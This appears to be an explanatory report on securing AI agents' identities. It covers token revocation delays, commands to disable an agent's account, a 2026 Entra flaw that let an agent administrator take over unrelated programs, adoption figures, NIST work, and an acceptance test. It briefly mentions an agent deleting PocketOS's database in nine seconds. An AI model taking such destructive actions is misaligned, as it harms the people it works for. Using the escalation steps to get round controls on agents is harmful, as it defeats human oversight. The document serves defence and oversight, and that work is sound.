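The Linux command `useradd` normally assigns the user ID after the highest one in use, so if `agent` was the newest account when Alice deleted it, the next account will also get 1001. Before deleting `agent`, she can run `sudo find / -uid 1001` to list its files, then give them to another account. Disabling the account permanently instead of deleting it is simpler and keeps old audit records easy to read.

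Entra has less of this problem inside its own directory. Microsoft says the service automatically cleans up connected entries and allows deletions to be reversed. But Entra can't find an SSH key that somebody added by hand at another company, so the register has to list every place where the agent has a credential.

### How long a disabled agent keeps its access

Disabling an identity stops the agent from getting new tokens, but it may not cancel the ones the agent already has. Many services check tokens offline, verifying the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they can't detect that someone has disabled the agent.

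If the agent gets a 60-minute token at 10:00 and the employer disables the agent at 10:01, the code-hosting site will still accept the token for 59 minutes, until 11:00. If the employer is equally likely to disable the agent at any point in the token's life, the token will keep working for 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. An agent that sends one request a second could make 3,600 requests in 60 minutes.

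Exchanging tokens can lengthen the delay. At 10:59 the agent could present the same token to a second service and get a new credential that lasts another hour. If that service also checks offline, the agent keeps some access until 11:59, almost two hours after the employer disabled it. Anthropic limits a new token to at most twice the remaining life of the old one, which would cut that last hour to two minutes.

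Companies have asked for something faster. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes responses to a separate NIST consultation on agent security, and lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and others in favor of unique credentials and "machine-speed revocation". Several of them sell products that would provide these. The methods available today work as follows:

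| Method | Longest access after disabling | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, checked offline | 60 minutes | The delay |
| 5-minute tokens, checked offline | 5 minutes | Agents soon stop if the issuer fails |
| Online check, with answers reused for 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | Services depend on the issuer all the time |
| Online check on every request | Almost none for new requests | The most traffic, and the same dependence |
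| Stopping the agent's process | None from that process | Copies of the token still work elsewhere |

Shortening token lifetimes from 60 minutes to five adds little load. The employer's 200 agents would request 2,400 tokens an hour (40 a minute) instead of 200. Issuer outages are a bigger concern. During a ten-minute outage, every agent with a five-minute token would lose access at some point, compared with about a sixth of those with 60-minute tokens.

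With online checks, the service checks with the issuer that the token is still valid. If each of the 200 agents made one request a second, checking every request would send the issuer 12,000 checks a minute, 300 times as many as with five-minute tokens. The service also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't respond. Refusing all requests would stop all the work, but accepting them would let a disabled agent back in. A reasonable compromise is to use short-lived tokens for ordinary work and check online before deletions, releases and payments.

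Stopping the process is the fastest way to end whatever the agent is doing on Alice's laptop. These commands block new logins to the account, including logins with an SSH key, and then stop its programs:

```
sudo usermod --expiredate 1 agent
sudo pkill -KILL -u agent
```

Alice also has to disable any scheduled job or systemd service that would restart the agent. These steps don't cancel a token that a thief has copied, or a deletion that a remote service has accepted but not yet carried out.

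The employer should disable the agent's identity first, then stop its processes, then block the agent directly at the services where it could do the most harm. If Alice stops the process at 10:00 but her employer doesn't disable the identity until 10:10, a thief with the agent's private key could get a new 60-minute token at 10:09 and use it until 11:09.

Entra lets an administrator disable one agent, a blueprint with all its agents, or every agent in the organization. Microsoft cautions that the last option can break existing products and push teams toward identities that are harder to recognize as agents. When an administrator marks an agent as compromised in the security reports, Microsoft raises its risk level to high, but this blocks the agent only if the company already has a rule that blocks high-risk agents. Entra applies such rules when an agent requests a token, so services that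 check tokens offline may keep accepting one issued earlier. An administrator who needs to stop an agent quickly should use the Disable button. If an agent really was compromised, Microsoft says to replace its credentials before restoring it.

Even instant revocation wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which its agent deleted in nine seconds. Revocation also doesn't help much if nobody notices the problem. If an employer takes six hours to discover that an agent is misbehaving, replacing 60-minute tokens with five-minute ones only cuts the longest the agent could continue from seven hours to six hours and five minutes. Better alerts would help that employer more than shorter tokens.

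### The flaw in Entra's agent administrator role

The administrators and software that manage agents' identities can also fail. In April 2026, Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* described a flaw in Entra that let an administrator who was supposed to manage only agents take over unrelated programs.

Microsoft had created a role called Agent ID Administrator for people who manage agents' directory entries. Silverfort, an identity security company, found that a person with only this role could do the following:

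1. Choose a service principal (Entra's usual entry for a program) that had nothing to do with agents, and become its owner.
2. Use the rights of an owner to add a new password or certificate to it.
3. Log in as that program, with all its permissions.

In a demonstration, Silverfort's test user took over a program that held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful one in Entra. Silverfort doesn't report that anyone used the flaw in a real attack, and says few organizations had assigned the role yet.

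The likely cause is that Microsoft built agent identities as a special kind of service principal. The role permitted its holder to change the owners of agents' entries, and Entra apparently didn't check that the entry belonged to an agent. Silverfort inferred this from testing Entra from the outside. The same method failed on application objects, a different type of entry, which fits this explanation. Microsoft's documentation described the role as privileged, but the administration website didn't mark it that way, so a company might have given it out too freely.

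| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Silverfort finds the flaw |
| 1 March | Silverfort reports it to Microsoft |
| 26 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 4 April | The attack stops working in a pre-release version of the fix |
| 9 April | Microsoft confirms that the fix has reached all customers |

The fix came 39 days after the report. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents, and anyone who tries gets an error.

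This is a drawback of giving agents their own identities. A hijacked agent that borrows Alice's identity can do what Alice can do, but here an intruder who took over one agent administrator's account might have gained control of the company's whole directory, including systems that no agent had ever used. Because the flaw was in a shared service, it affected every customer at once, but Microsoft could also fix it for all of them.

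The damage depended on programs with excessive permissions that existed before the agents did, so separate identities were not the only cause. Silverfort found at least one such program in about 99% of its customers' directories. An employer should still treat anyone who manages agents as a powerful administrator, and set alerts for changes to the owners or credentials of important programs.

### How many organizations identify their agents

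Estimates of how many organizations give AI agents separate identities vary widely, and the best-known ones come from companies that sell related products. In Gravitee's 2026 report, only about a fifth of organizations treated agents as principals in their own right, and nearly half used shared API keys. Silverfort examined its customers' Entra directories the same year and found that slightly more than half used agent identities, and that almost half of those customers had more than 100.

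The two results could both be true, because Gravitee reports how organizations treat their agents, whereas Silverfort counted entries in a directory. Silverfort would count a company with 150 agent identities in Entra as a user of agent identities, even if all its programmers ran coding agents under their own accounts. Microsoft products such as Copilot Studio can also create these identities, so some of the customers may not have deliberately chosen to use them.

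Silverfort's sample is also unusual because it includes only organizations that use Entra and buy identity security, which are probably ahead of the average company. Silverfort doesn't say how many there are. Gravitee, by contrast, has an incentive to report a low figure, since that makes the problem its customers might pay to solve look larger. The figures are good evidence that shared keys remain common and that some organizations already have hundreds of agent identities to maintain. They don't establish what share of agents has its own identity, which would require counting the agents, including those on people's laptops.

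### Where NIST's project stands

NIST's work on agent identity is still at the planning stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with industry, took comments on the concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk announcement, reports that the concept paper drew over 600 formal responses and that these have shaped a planned project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorize agents.

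The center's new online resource hub now includes a summary of the comments. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence" and replaces "AI" in the project's name.) The center no longer sets a deadline for comments and plans to publish material and review responses as they come in.

NIST has also published two posts from the project. The first, in August, drew on the comments and reported that specialists are still working toward a preferred way to deploy agents. It added that some organizations running short-lived agents don't realize that these agents need equally short-lived credentials. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

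On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines aren't specific to agents, but an employer can use them without waiting for NIST's demonstration project.

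The Technology Policy Institute found a consensus in the other consultation that NIST's main digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In its response, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that identity systems cannot yet provide all the detailed control that people expect from them.

### An acceptance test

Alice's employer can test its arrangement before any of these standards are ready. It should run the tests before an agent's first real job, and again after any change to the agent's model, harness, permissions or operating system. The tester should type the commands directly in the agent's account rather than ask the agent to try them. A well-behaved agent might decline to open Alice's SSH key even if its account can read it, and the test would then miss that access.

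The time limits below are examples, and the employer should choose its own in advance. Checks 8 to 10 need a test sponsor, a test administrator and a test agent.

| | Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the agent in the register | The entry gives its purpose, model, permissions, credentials, sponsor and next review date, and the sponsor confirms them |
| 2 | From the agent's account, try to open Alice's home directory and search for credentials | The system denies access, and the search finds only the agent's own credentials |
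| 3 | Use the agent's token on a repository outside its job | The code-hosting site refuses |
| 4 | Have Bob ask the agent for a file that only Alice and the agent may open | Bob doesn't get the file |
| 5 | Delete a test file as the agent, then give the logs to someone who wasn't there | Within 30 minutes, they can name the agent, the job, the instruction and the person who gave it |
| 6 | Disable the agent and confirm that Alice can still work | Alice can edit, commit and upload, and the agent can't get a new token |
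| 7 | Keep using a copy of the agent's old token after disabling it | Every service refuses the token within five minutes |
| 8 | Mark the agent's sponsor as having left | A new sponsor confirms the agent's purpose within two weeks, or the employer disables the agent |
| 9 | As someone who may manage only agents, try to become the owner of an unrelated program | The directory refuses and sends an alert |
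| 10 | Delete the agent, then create an account with the same name and UID | The new account can't open the old agent's files, log in to its database or collect its credentials |
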